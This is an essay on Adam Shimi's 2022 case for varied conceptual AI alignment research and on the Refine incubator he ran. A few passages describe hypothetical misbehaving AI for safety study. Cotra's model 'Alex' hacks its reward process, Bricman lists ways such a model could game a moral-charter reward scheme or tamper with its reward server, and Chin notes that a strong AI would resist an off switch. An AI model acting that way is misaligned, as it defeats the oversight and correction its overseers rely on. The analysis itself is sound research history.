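# Adam Shimi's case for diversifying conceptual alignment research, and the Refine incubator

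## The argument for more varied alignment research, April to August 2022

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it. In 2022 Adam Shimi, who led the epistemology team at the London alignment company Conjecture, argued that the field needed far more researchers taking far more varied approaches to this problem. He built Refine, a three-month research incubator, to produce such researchers. Five people took part between August and October 2022. By Shimi's own scoring, Refine missed its target entirely, and he did not run a second cohort.

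The main statement of the case is Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which Shimi posted on 20 July 2022. When a reader asked in the comments what "conceptual" meant, Shimi answered that more and more people were working on alignment, but most of the newcomers ran experiments or studied empirical questions. Conceptual researchers formulate solutions or try to clear up confusion about the main notions. The distinction does not depend on the kind of AI a researcher has in mind. Shimi placed most of Paul Christiano's work on the conceptual side, even though Christiano coined the term "prosaic alignment" for work that assumes advanced AI will resemble current machine learning.

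Few people did alignment research of any kind in 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a head count from that year, estimated that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers, with a plausible range from 99 to 558. Earlier estimates were lower: about 50 for 2020, fewer than 100 for 2021, and between 100 and 200 in other counts from 2022. (The 2025 update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, put the number at about 600.) These totals combine conceptual and experimental work. But only about 80 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, where much of the conceptual work appears, in the six months before the 2022 count, and most of them probably posted once, so a reasonable guess is that it had a few dozen regular contributors.

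Not everyone thought the field was short of theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from March 2023, also put the field at about 300 people, but criticized many of them for doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. Shimi could accept this criticism and keep his argument, since his complaint was about the lack of variety as well as the small number of researchers.

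### The July argument

Stripped down, it runs like this:

1. None of the current approaches appears to give a full solution, especially if little time remains.
2. Answers to hard scientific questions have often come from bits of evidence that many different attempts turned up, and that somebody combined at the end.
3. We should expect alignment to be hard.
4. So the field needs many more people working on it from many different angles.

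The shortcomings of current approaches are a reason for more work of any kind, including more work on the best of those approaches. The case for variety specifically depends on the historical claim and on alignment being the kind of problem the history applies to.

For the expectation that alignment is hard, Shimi relied on an earlier post, Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*. The phrase comes from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, by way of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and two co-authors. It means the habit of spelling out and questioning the assumptions behind a theory or an experiment. Shimi listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually get to make, and that alignment researchers may not:

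- *Boundedness.* Engineers design a bridge for a known range of loads. Nobody has a useful upper limit on how strongly a future AI could push the world toward some outcome.
- *Direct access.* A chemist can probe the substance in the flask. In 2022 AI systems of the relevant strength did not exist.
- *Iteration.* Apollo engineers broke things, fixed them and tried again. A bad enough first failure with a powerful AI would leave no second try.
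- *Relaxed ergodicity.* For many systems, the range of present behavior is a decent guide to future behavior. Strong optimization makes improbable states of the world probable, so the guide fails.
- *Closedness.* Researchers like to study a thing in isolation. Attackers in computer security get around this by exploiting what the model left out, such as a processor's power consumption, and a strong optimizer might do likewise.
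- *Newtonian reaction.* Push an object and it moves as predicted. Block some of a cancer's signaling pathways and the cancer may adapt by using the others.

Other fields have lost one or two of these assumptions. Shimi claims that alignment researchers lose all six together, and that the losses compound: if nobody can bound the damage from a first failure, nobody can iterate safely, and then waiting for direct access is dangerous too. In the body of the post, he asked readers only to debate the assumptions openly. The July argument depends on Conjecture's own view, given in an appendix, that each assumption breaks by default.

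The argument also depends on alignment being solvable only by combining many angles, which doesn't follow from its being hard. A hard problem could resist everyone for decades and then be solved by one method that people pursued for long enough. Two other pieces of Shimi's writing are relevant to this gap.

### Productive mistakes and the ten copies

On 9 April 2022 Shimi published Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. He wrote that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress. A productive mistake is an idea that is wrong or insufficient but reveals part of the eventual answer. Shimi took the term from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who remembered his friend Yutaka Taniyama as making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimura and Taniyama formulated the conjecture that Andrew Wiles later proved in order to prove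 Fermat's Last Theorem. Shimi also cites Copernicus, whose sun-centered system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's.

Shimi reviewed seven lines of alignment work, giving his doubts about each and then what he thought it contributed. The Alignment Research Center had posed a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, roughly how to get a model to report the information it holds. Shimi disagreed with the constraints, the statement of the problem and every proposed solution. He still valued the problem because it pushed people to solve it or explain why they couldn't. Steve Byrnes worked on aligning AI that resembles the brain. Shimi doubted that such AI would arrive first, but thought Byrnes had found a sound way to apply results from neuroscience to alignment.

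Shimi then argued for variety on the grounds of diminishing returns. He thought each researcher was good at drawing out certain kinds of evidence. His example was Einstein, who was a weaker mathematician than Henri Poincaré but got further because he had a knack for seeing what was implicit in physics that everybody already knew. A tenth copy of any researcher would mostly repeat the first one's work, so Shimi thought it missed the point to ask, as people in the field liked to, which alignment researcher one would want ten copies of.

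This is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how fast the returns fall, which Shimi didn't estimate. With a few dozen regular contributors spread over at least seven agendas, it isn't obvious that any single angle was nearly exhausted in 2022. Someone could accept the argument about copies and still want to add two more researchers like Christiano before adding one with an entirely new idea.

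### When pluralism pays

In *Levels of Pluralism*, published a week after the July post, Shimi tried to state when it helps to pursue several lines of research in parallel, which he calls pluralism. He pictures a problem as a space with very many dimensions, where bits of evidence are clustered in some places and scattered in others. Nobody can see in that many dimensions, so researchers look through frames that flatten the space and bring out some of its features. These frames are operationalizations, the sets of choices that turn a vague problem into one concrete enough to work on. Classical mechanics has three, the Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which work best in different settings. In alignment, one operationalization is to assume that advanced AI will resemble current machine learning, and another is to assume that it will resemble a brain.

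Shimi then distinguishes four levels at which researchers can be pluralist.

| Level | What varies | When it pays | Shimi's example | His counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Methods and analogies within one researcher or tradition | The evidence is scattered, with no rich vein | Archaeologists reconstructing a Maya sacrifice | Einstein, Boltzmann |
| Approach | Attacks on one version of the problem | Evidence lies in more than one place | Electrolysis of water | Newtonian mechanics |
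| Operationalization | Ways of making the problem concrete | Several framings are decently productive | Chemical formulas | Comparative linguistics |
| Problem | The problem itself | Evidence about another problem bears on the original | None found | None given |

The archaeological case comes from the philosopher Adrian Currie, who calls historical scientists "methodological omnivores". To reconstruct the burning of two men in a pit at Tikal in the fifth century, researchers combined the pathology of the remains, isotope studies, colonial-era texts, oral narratives, architecture and iconography, because they would have learned little from any one source alone.

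Shimi expected most of the benefit to come from varying approaches and operationalizations. He was wary of varying the problems themselves, because people who can choose among problems drift toward the easy ones, which is fine for general progress but bad when one particular problem has to be solved.

### Two cases from chemistry

Shimi took the electrolysis case from Hasok Chang, a Cambridge historian and philosopher of science, and quotes Chang's book *Is Water H2O?* at length. Chang (2012) gives a shorter version in *Water*, a lecture on the same material.

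In 1800 Alessandro Volta invented the battery, and experimenters found that passing a current through water produced hydrogen and oxygen and nothing else. This looked like proof that water is a compound, as Lavoisier had argued against the older view that it is an element. But William Nicholson raised a problem in the first paper on the subject. If the current splits each particle of water in two, both gases should appear in the same place, but they appear at separate electrodes, which can be inches apart.

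Johann Wilhelm Ritter concluded, contrary to Lavoisier, that water is an element, which combines with negative electricity at one electrode to make hydrogen and with positive electricity at the other to make oxygen. Lavoisier's defenders had several replies. One was that the current draws a single ingredient out of the water around each electrode and leaves an excess of the other. Another was that electricity carries one ingredient invisibly to the opposite electrode. Theodor Grotthuss proposed a chain of water molecules between the electrodes. The negative electrode takes hydrogen from the nearest molecule, the oxygen left behind takes hydrogen from the next, and so on until the oxygen at the far end is left without hydrogen and comes off as gas.

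None of these convinced everybody, and chemists carried on for decades without settling on one. Almost a century after Volta, Svante Arrhenius proposed that water contains ions before any current flows and that the electrodes pick them up, which meant the original question had been badly posed. In the passages that Shimi quotes, Chang argues that Arrhenius needed three rival systems to develop his theory: Berzelius supplied charged ions, Faraday weakened the reliance on electrostatic reasoning, and Clausius supplied the idea that molecules break apart spontaneously. If one system had eliminated the others, Arrhenius could not have reached his theory by that path.

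This example supports Shimi's argument well, though less neatly than he suggests. It took most of a century, and he thought alignment researchers might have 5 to 15 years. In April he replied that one should then look for ways to accelerate science, but he had no assurance that this would work. Mainstream chemists also excluded Ritter's theory without properly refuting it, and the variety of theories that Arrhenius drew on came from people who mostly agreed that water was a compound. Chang regards the exclusion as a lapse from pluralism. But one could read the same history as evidence that variety within a shared frame was enough, whereas Shimi wanted people who would break with the shared frame.

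Chang also tells a story about Arrhenius's professor, Per Cleve. When Cleve heard the new theory, he said it was very interesting and said good-bye. He later explained that he had seen a great many theories come and go, and had inferred that this one would go too. That inference is sensible in a field full of rival ideas, but here it would have meant rejecting the right answer.

The case of chemical formulas concerns framings of a problem. Hydrogen and oxygen combine into water in a ratio of about 1 to 8 by weight. An oxygen atom therefore weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if the formula is HO, and 16 times as much if it is H2O. A chemist needs the atomic weights to find the formula and the formula to find the atomic weights, so weighing alone can't determine either. Nineteenth-century chemists pursued several definitions of the atom side by side, based on weights, gas volumes, what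 electrolysis separates, and what can substitute for what in a compound. By the 1860s they had largely converged on H2O. Schummer (2013), in *Book Review*, found Chang convincing on the value of this competition, but thought his clear-cut division of the chemists into five systems was exaggerated. If Schummer is right, the chemists' approaches look less separate than Shimi's picture suggests.

Shimi himself gave counterexamples in which a single approach succeeded. Newtonian mechanics used one approach from the *Principia* to space rockets. Comparative linguists use one method to reconstruct lost parent languages such as Proto-Indo-European. They treat similarities between languages as inherited from a common ancestor and differences mostly as the result of sound change. The method has worked very well, and later evidence has confirmed some remarkably specific predictions. Discussing Einstein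 and Boltzmann, Shimi pointed out that success without pluralism shows only that pluralism was unnecessary in those cases. That is true, but by the same reasoning, the chemists' success with pluralism does not show that they needed it.

*Levels of Pluralism* leaves open whether alignment is more like electrochemistry or comparative linguistics. Shimi wrote that he was not yet arguing for pluralism, and that much work remained before his criteria could be applied to alignment. In August he explicitly stated his intuition that the evidence about alignment is dispersed and that no single trick will gather it, but he did not derive this from the model.

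### Shapes of mind, and why newcomers converge

If the evidence is dispersed, the next question is who will find it. In August Shimi introduced the notion of a shape of mind, the way of framing problems that a person gets from their education, knowledge and life. In the geometric picture, it is a cluster of similar frames that a person favors. John Wentworth approaches alignment like a statistical physicist and Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist, so they notice different things. Life outside research matters too, because people from unusual backgrounds more easily see assumptions that others take for granted.

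Conjecture's July post lists three obstacles that keep such people from contributing. Most routes into conceptual work relied on mentorship by established researchers. The main example was SERI MATS, a training program in which newcomers work on their mentors' agendas. Shimi acknowledged the obvious benefits of mentorship, but thought that newcomers also absorb their mentors' ontological commitments (assumptions about what the problem consists of) and then struggle to see the problem any other way.

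Mistaken ideas about entry requirements were another obstacle. Candidates believed they had to know all the previous literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Shimi thought a few key ideas were enough to start, because the field had "more breadth than depth". He also thought much good conceptual work used only basic mathematics and philosophy.

People who set out alone also got almost no feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum. Feedback came mainly from other researchers, whom newcomers usually didn't know.

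Shimi offered these as observations from inside the field, without data, and two of them conflict. A newcomer needs feedback from someone who understands the problem, but nearly everyone who understood it had a research agenda. Refine addressed this with a generalist mentor, who comments on any approach without supervising work on their own agenda.

### Objections in April

Readers had already raised several difficulties in the comments on Conjecture's April post. One commenter agreed that things probably go well in worlds with a variety of approaches, but doubted that anyone should push for variety directly. The commenter argued that variety should ideally come from many people thinking about the problem in a principled way, and that pushing for it directly may lead people to abandon principled thinking too early and produce "a lot of wacky approaches". The commenter added that great ideas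 have often looked like garbage at first, but that presumably many bad ideas have too, and asked whether the great ones had anything recognizable in common at the time.

The question is fair, but Shimi's histories can't answer it, because they all begin from ideas that later proved useful and leave out the strange theories that led nowhere. A related comment asked what a researcher should aim for between a complete solution and wacky long shots, since both seem like the wrong target.

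Many of the historical examples also differ from alignment, because they show an odd idea leading to the solution of *some* important problem, while alignment researchers need to solve a specific one. This objection applies strongly to some of Shimi's examples, such as computer science emerging from a dispute over the foundations of mathematics. It applies less to electrolysis, where chemists had a definite puzzle from 1800 onward and eventually resolved it, though with no deadline. Shimi later came to distrust pluralism about problems, which concedes much of the point.

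Another commenter wanted even more variety in the research. The commenter argued that mathematicians have proved some problems unsolvable, so if everyone in a field assumes that its problem has a solution, at least a few oddballs should try to prove that it doesn't. Shimi told the commenter privately that he was open to the idea, and sent a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing.

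### The exchange with Ngo

The most developed challenge came from Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had also designed a widely used introductory course. In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, dated 25 April, Ngo (2022) proposed the heuristic that someone who has made a breakthrough on a hard scientific problem should be able to explain the key insight compellingly. Listeners needn't agree that it solves the problem, but they should readily see that it is the type of idea that would be important if true. Einstein's claim that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test. Ngo admitted there were exceptions. The best was Turing machines, which even a careful listener might at first have taken for a complicated mess.

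Ngo looked for such insights in the existing alignment proposals and found none strong enough for the hard version of the problem. He thought this was because the pressures that produce general intelligence also push toward misalignment by default. He argued that loosely directed exploration, which often yields measurable improvements in ordinary machine learning, tends in alignment to yield proposals whose flaws one can no longer spot. If that is right, Shimi's approach of generating many unusual ideas could produce more proposals that look sound but are wrong.

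Shimi replied in the comments that Ngo's test was too strict. He predicted that tracing any great solution back far enough would reveal a crucial step that did not look like the right type of idea at the time. Researchers built on that step and then discarded it. He accused Ngo of a double standard for judging Darwin and Einstein by their finished theories but Turing by his first construction. He also argued that some insights change the criteria for judging ideas. Galileo redefined rest and motion to fit a moving Earth, which would have looked to his contemporaries like changing the standard to suit his conclusion. Shimi thought that Ngo's test, used alone, would rule out productive mistakes before anyone could develop them.

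Ngo rejected the charge of a double standard, since Darwin's insight had also needed decades of work before it became a mature theory. But he liked productive mistakes, and restated his worry as one about labeling. He was concerned that readers couldn't easily tell whether a researcher was claiming an insight that could solve alignment, or had made little progress and was pursuing the best lead available. Shimi agreed with that version. He was suspicious of people who claimed to have found a path to alignment, but excited by some of their mistakes.

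By the end they mostly agreed on the value of half-formed ideas. They had not settled how to tell a productive mistake from one that is merely appealing without the benefit of hindsight, a judgment that anyone running an incubator has to make regularly.

In *Levels of Pluralism*, Shimi also deliberately set aside the psychology and sociology of research so that he could find the ideal strategy first. He left out how hard it is for people to keep several approaches in mind, whether a field has the resources for the right amount of variety, and how to organize it. He compared this to the approximations physicists make, but admitted that it was in tension with his own advice about unexamined assumptions, because these factors might matter too much to leave out. A three-month program with one mentor and five participants would have to deal with all of them.

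## How Refine was designed and run, April to October 2022

Shimi opened applications for Refine on 15 April 2022, three months before he published the full argument for it. The idea came from his frustration with the slow growth of conceptual research, and from an earlier plan for an independent lab with Jessica Cooper. He offered four or five people a three-month fellowship to find, formulate and get funding for new research bets, ideas promising enough to spend a few months testing for further potential. He wanted each fellow to finish with one bet that deserved another six months of funded work.

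Fellows would get about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel, housing and a desk in Conjecture's London office. They would not have to work on Conjecture's agendas or collaborate with the company afterward, and Shimi wrote that he was looking for bets he wouldn't have thought of himself. This was part of his answer to the worry that newcomers absorb their mentors' assumptions.

In a July post, Conjecture said it had cut the teaching from a month to two weeks, which left ten weeks for the participants' own ideas. The program would now start in France and move to London later. Shimi told a reader that administrative problems would otherwise have made it partly remote, and that he wanted everyone in the same place throughout. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the cohort.

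### Selection

Shimi selected for three things, in this order of priority:

1. Being "relentlessly resourceful".
2. Access to weird and different ideas and ways of framing a problem.
3. Understanding of the alignment problem.

The phrase "relentlessly resourceful" comes from a 2009 essay on what to look for in startup founders by Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup incubator Y Combinator. Graham argued that persistence alone isn't enough in any interesting field, because the difficulties are new and nobody knows in advance how hard they are, so a founder has to keep trying different things. Shimi saw the same trait in good researchers, who stay with a question, put up with being confused about it, and don't hide the confusion behind mathematics too early. He modeled Refine on incubators like Graham's.

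To explain the second criterion, Shimi retold a story about a professional juggler who took his moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper punch machine. Other jugglers could copy the moves but not the inspiration.

Shimi put knowledge of alignment last because he thought candidates overestimate the entry requirements. He assumed that anyone who bothered to apply would understand the problem well enough to start, and he thought familiarity could even be a drawback, because it narrows what seems worth considering.

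But the advertising worked against selecting for strange ideas, because it may have missed most of the people who had them. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi's retrospective from November 2022, the call went out on websites, Slack groups and Discord servers of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where people already discussed alignment a great deal.

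### The teaching

Before the program started, participants were to read five posts by established researchers who see the alignment problem quite differently, a reasonable precaution against adopting any one view. Andrew Critch describes how many AI systems interacting in an economy could cause a catastrophe. John Wentworth argues for studying the foundations of agency, Evan Hubinger asks how anyone could become confident that a machine-learning system is safe, and Paul Christiano explains his research method. Nate Soares argues that an AI's capabilities may carry over to new situations when its alignment does not.

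Shimi planned to spend the first taught week on the history and philosophy of science, including productive mistakes, pluralism and epistemological vigilance. The second would cover a map of conceptual alignment research and unbounded atomic optimization, an idea he published in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) just before the cohort began.

Unbounded atomic optimization is an attempt to say what makes alignment hard without assuming a particular kind of AI. Optimization here means pushing the world toward some set of states. It is unbounded if nobody knows how strong it can get, and atomic if nobody can in practice interrupt it before it finishes. The term "atomic" comes from distributed computing, where other processes can't observe an atomic operation halfway through. Examples include an AI that improved itself too fast for people to react, and an economy full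 of AI systems that people could stop only through a worldwide agreement they failed to reach. Shimi argued that the general danger is at least as probable as any specific story, so finding one story far-fetched doesn't rule out the risk.

Shimi thought the abstraction could unify different operationalizations of the problem, such as Christiano's and Byrnes's. But it is also his own substantial assumption about what the problem consists of. According to the retrospective, the discussions were mostly about unbounded atomic optimization and epistemological vigilance. The participants avoided working under an established researcher, but they learned the problem largely through Shimi's ideas. He might not have minded, because he openly wanted to steer them toward what he considered the hard part.

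The teaching also seems to have been shorter than planned. Participants published their first posts on 13 August, after a week of readings and exercises. A week later, two of them said they were at the end of their first week of working on ideas.

### The ten-week loop

For the rest of the program, Conjecture's July post set out a cycle:

1. The participant comes up with an idea and explores it.
2. The participant and the mentor discuss what the idea assumes, what is interesting about it as a productive mistake, and where it fails.
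3. They close the idea or keep it open. They close it if it isn't relevant to alignment, if other things are more urgent, or if they see no clear way to improve or extend it.
4. If they close it, the participant writes it up and starts in a new direction. If they keep it open, the participant goes back to the first step with the questions that the discussion raised.

This was the remedy for the lack of feedback, since participants would get comments on each pass through the loop. Writing up the closed ideas would also keep any productive mistakes available to other researchers.

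Shimi himself was the generalist mentor, which also saved the scarce time of established conceptual researchers. The third step is the weak point, because "no clear way to improve it" describes many bad ideas but would probably also have described some of the odd early steps that Shimi admired in the history of science. With only one mentor, much depended on his judgment in telling the two apart.

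Shimi worried about the effect of constant judgment on people whose work might not produce results for years. He decided to evaluate participants when selecting them and in the post-mortem, and in between to think only about how to help them. To get them outside comments, he held days on which everybody published something. By the third, in mid-September, he was still pushing for new ideas over clear writing, and he wrote in *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* that most of the work on clarity would wait until October.

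### An engineer's idea, August to October

Chin Ze Shen, who had worked as an engineer in the oil and gas industry, published *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* on 20 August. It asks whether the methods that keep industrial plants safe could help with AI. One principle behind these methods is Heinrich's law, which holds that for every workplace accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. The exact numbers don't matter much, as the main idea is that reducing near misses will eventually reduce disasters.

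Chin went through several of the engineers' tools. A bow-tie diagram has a dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers on both sides. In the Swiss cheese model, every barrier has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up, so several imperfect barriers can be much safer than one.

Chin acknowledged that this approach assumes AI will improve fairly slowly and early accidents will be mild enough that people survive to learn from them. This is close to the assumption of iteration, which Shimi had warned alignment researchers not to take for granted. Chin added that the tools were designed for bounded problems, that they might distract from the hard part of alignment, and that the questions they raised were mostly common sense. Chin expected the post to be useful at least as a productive mistake.

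The loop on this idea stayed open. In September Chin worked through Dan Hendrycks's course on machine-learning safety and wrote a summary and critique of it. On 31 October Chin published *Embedding safety in ML development*, which builds its whole argument around the bow-tie diagram. The hazard is now misalignment, and the threats are the AI's optimization and its influence over the world. One barrier against optimization is a quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from, say, the best 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one. Barriers against influence include confining the AI and refusing to deploy it. If these fail, there might still be an off switch. Chin explains how nearly every barrier could fail. For example, a strong AI would resist the off switch because it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

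This version is much more precise than the August one, and Vanessa Kosoy, an established alignment researcher, had given feedback on it. But Chin wrote that none of the ideas were new, that none of the measures would work against a strong artificial general intelligence, and that safety requirements often turn into box-ticking. The main assumption was still that the first dangerous systems might be weak enough to contain. The loop had improved the idea but had not turned it into a new approach to the hard version of the problem.

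### Bricman's benchmarks

Paul Bricman planned to use his time at Refine to look at a dozen or so connections between current machine learning and other disciplines, and to collect them on a website where readers could raise objections.

Machine-learning researchers usually compare methods on shared tests, and Bricman's *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios* suggests comparing alignment proposals the same way, using written stories of AI catastrophe as the tests. Bricman used a story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a company trains a model called Alex on human feedback. Alex behaves well in the laboratory, gets access to the internet, and then maneuvers into a position where it can reliably get high reward, for instance by hacking the reward process.

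Bricman tried two proposals on this story. One, "deontic arrays", starts with a large charter of moral principles and a second charter that negates each of them. The developers then reward Alex for actions from which, as judged by a model, the original principles follow more readily than the negations. Bricman then listed ways Alex could beat the scheme, such as exploiting quirks in what the judging model rates as moral, or tampering with the server that computes the reward.

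Bricman discussed the obvious problems with tests like these. A proposal could do well on the known stories and fail on one nobody had thought of, and the score also depends on the grader's imagination. Bricman answered that even a noisy signal helps in deciding what to work on, which seems right as long as nobody mistakes a good score for evidence of safety.

A longer proposal in September used language models to extend the charter to new situations. Bricman's *Hypothesis Subspace* collects that proposal, two others, and three essays on more general topics, such as the stability of coupled optimizers.

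Chin and Bricman both borrowed from fields outside alignment, as Shimi had hoped. But both shared Christiano's starting assumption that dangerous AI would grow out of existing machine learning. In Shimi's terms, they varied the approach more than the operationalization.

### The cohort

The other three participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake and Linda Linsefors. Four of the five came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Shimi noted that none were British or American, and later said that part of his original frustration was the lack of in-person programs for people outside America.

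*Refine*, a list of posts about the program on the discussion site LessWrong, includes eight by Bricman, seven by Chin, three by Gietelink Oldenziel and one by Linsefors. The list looks incomplete, because Shimi counted about 25 posts by participants on the Alignment Forum alone. Leake's absence from it therefore doesn't mean that Leake wrote nothing.

Two participants were already deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and only one was relatively new. Even Chin, who had come across alignment only a year or two earlier, had read the standard books and taken the field's main introductory course. So the pilot tested whether a generalist mentor could help people who already mostly knew the problem develop their own agendas. It provides much less evidence about Shimi's more interesting claim, that people with unusual backgrounds could contribute if someone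 reached them before they learned to see the problem as everyone else did.

### Other programs in 2022

Shimi was enthusiastic about the other training programs of the time, but didn't think any of them would produce the variety he wanted.

He called SERI MATS's approach the accelerated PhD model. It looked for people who thought like the mentors, but differently enough to disagree productively. The contrast with Refine may have been less sharp at first, since a participant in the 2021–22 MATS pilot later remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds.

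AI Safety Camp had changed over the years. Shimi thought its early editions lacked detailed feedback from generalist mentors. He had helped with the latest edition, which he considered another accelerated PhD.

The program most similar to Refine was PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers who study intelligent behavior in biological and social systems. It also aimed for variety, but it looked for people whose relevance was already clear to established alignment researchers, and it didn't necessarily try to turn them into alignment researchers. Shimi thought its fellows would be good candidates for later Refine cohorts.

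AGI Safety Fundamentals, Ngo's introductory course, taught people about the field without asking them to produce research. Shimi thought Ngo's assumptions strongly influenced the course. Shimi's own assumptions arguably influenced Refine just as strongly, but its participants had most of three months to argue with him.

### The outside judges

Shimi chose, taught and mentored the participants, so he was badly placed to grade the results alone. Five established researchers (Byrnes, Hubinger, Kosoy, Wentworth and Ramana Kumar) each agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. This was a sensible check but not a perfectly independent one, because Wentworth and Hubinger had written two of the five posts on the reading list, and researchers with their own agendas may undervalue work that departs from those agendas.

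Conjecture's retrospective includes no verdict from any of the five. It reports that several unnamed alignment researchers thought the participants had a deep model of the alignment problem by the end. A footnote adds that there was also negative feedback, and that Shimi gave the praise extra weight because the field is generally so negative. The praise was also for understanding the problem, whereas Shimi had asked the judges to assess whether the participants produced exciting research.

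## The verdict, the closure and what followed, November 2022 to 2026

Shimi's retrospective, which Conjecture published on 24 November 2022, measured Refine against a single target: new conceptual researchers with radically different agendas of their own. He wanted more people like Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes. A few weeks after the program ended, he described the five participants as follows, without saying who was who:

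- Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still building a bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, meaning work that brings people into the field and supports them.
- One felt a need for more skills before working directly on alignment.

Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5. The score depends heavily on the word "radically". Perhaps two of the five met his April standard, which was a bet that deserved another six months of funded work.

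He also credited the program with making the participants more productive and helping them meet many alignment researchers, and he found some of their forum posts exciting. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most of them, perhaps all, to make relevant contributions eventually.

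The survey shows that participants valued their three months, but people who have just finished an intensive program with a supportive mentor usually do. Outside researchers praised the participants' grasp of the problem, but that is also hard to credit to Refine because some participants had already been working in alignment when they arrived.

### What a score of 0 out of 5 can show

Very few people have founded an alignment agenda that others recognize as distinct, so even a small success rate would have made Refine remarkable. If each of five participants had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the cohort would produce no such researcher 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). With a 20% chance each, it would still produce none about a third of the time. The result is strong evidence only against success rates close to one half, which would have been unreasonable to expect.

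Shimi also measured the result within weeks of the program's end, which is early for research that might need years to produce results. He had nothing to compare it with. When a reader asked for statistics on earlier cohorts of MATS or similar programs, he knew of none. The pilot therefore can't show whether Refine did better or worse than an apprenticeship would have with the same five people.

### Poor execution or the wrong target

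Shimi gave two explanations for the failure. One was that he had not tried hard enough to hit the target, at three stages.

Advertising, the first stage, had reached a crowd so homogeneous that, Shimi wrote, there was no way to end up with a linguist or a sociologist. In selection, he had not pressed hard enough for four traits: wanting to work on conceptual alignment right away, tolerating the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these, but each needed to improve on at least one. Finally, the program had spent too little time at the start building a detailed model of the problem. Shimi now wanted explicit exercises, an early effort to find holes in existing models, and a quick tour of the state of the art. He thought that with this grounding he would have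 spent less of his mentoring time translating ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

The evidence about advertising is the strongest, because four of the five participants are known to have been thinking seriously about alignment already. The evidence about traits is weak, because Shimi drew up the list after seeing the results and nearly anyone would fall short on one of four demanding traits. The complaint about teaching rests on his impression as the mentor, which is some evidence, but no second cohort tried the improved version.

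His remedies also work against each other. A sociologist who has never heard of alignment is unlikely to want to work on it right away. An overview of current research might help newcomers produce relevant work sooner, but it might also teach them to see the problem as everyone else does, which Refine was meant to prevent. Shimi had ranked understanding of alignment last among his selection criteria, but by November he considered a deep model of the problem a necessary first step. He may have been right to change his mind, but if so, a program is less likely to get both unusual perspectives and quick results.

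The other explanation was that the target was wrong. Shimi had become suspicious of goals as indirect as producing new researchers and new directions. He thought the key difficulty was finding out what concretely needs doing to solve alignment and what sort of person should do it, and a program like Refine leaves this to the next generation. He thought leaving it to them could be right if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he had "an angle and a plan", the work of his epistemology team, and he thought he was worse at field-building than practically every field-builder he knew.

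This argument hardly depends on the pilot's results. Even if three of the five had produced new agendas, Shimi could still have thought his own research a better use of his time. The argument is a good reason for one person with a neglected idea and little talent for field-building to stop running an incubator. It is a much weaker argument against incubators in general, and it fits poorly with the case he made in July. If no single approach is likely to be enough, his own plan was just one more approach, and other people would still need to produce the rest.

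### Conjecture's assessment

A day earlier, in a review of its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) had published its own verdict that Refine had worked better as field-building than as research. Most participants had said the main benefit was immersion in the field and a better understanding of the hard parts of alignment.

Conjecture judged all its work harshly, writing that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Its interpretability team, which tried to work out what happens inside neural networks, had found a new way to describe them but no clear use for it. Its epistemological work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". This last judgment matters for the closure because one of Shimi's main reasons for ending Refine, which had missed its own target, was to return to epistemology.

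Limited funds also changed Conjecture's strategy. It still believed that larger portfolios of bets gave the best chance of success, but it decided to concentrate on one unifying agenda for the time being. It described alignment funding as heavily constrained even before "recent events", presumably the collapse that month of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was among Conjecture's investors. A small company can consistently specialize while hoping that the field as a whole stays varied. But someone has to fund that variety, and Conjecture had spent a few months making its research easier for funders to understand, which slowed the research down. The pressure to be easily understood would presumably hurt a strange idea in its third month more than a familiar one.

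The new agenda was supposed to combine interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and tools for researchers. But Conjecture soon moved to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build limited AI systems that reason in humanlike ways, and many of its interpretability researchers left. By 2023 Shimi was working on other projects. In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software.

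### Leake and QACI

Tamsin Leake's later work is the best case for a higher score. In spring 2023 Leake announced Orthogonal, a European non-profit for agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their goals. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023), which Leake published under the online name carado, describes a plan to write down, entirely in mathematics, a goal that would lead to good outcomes if pursued, and to design an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it receives. Leake's main candidate for the goal was question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI).

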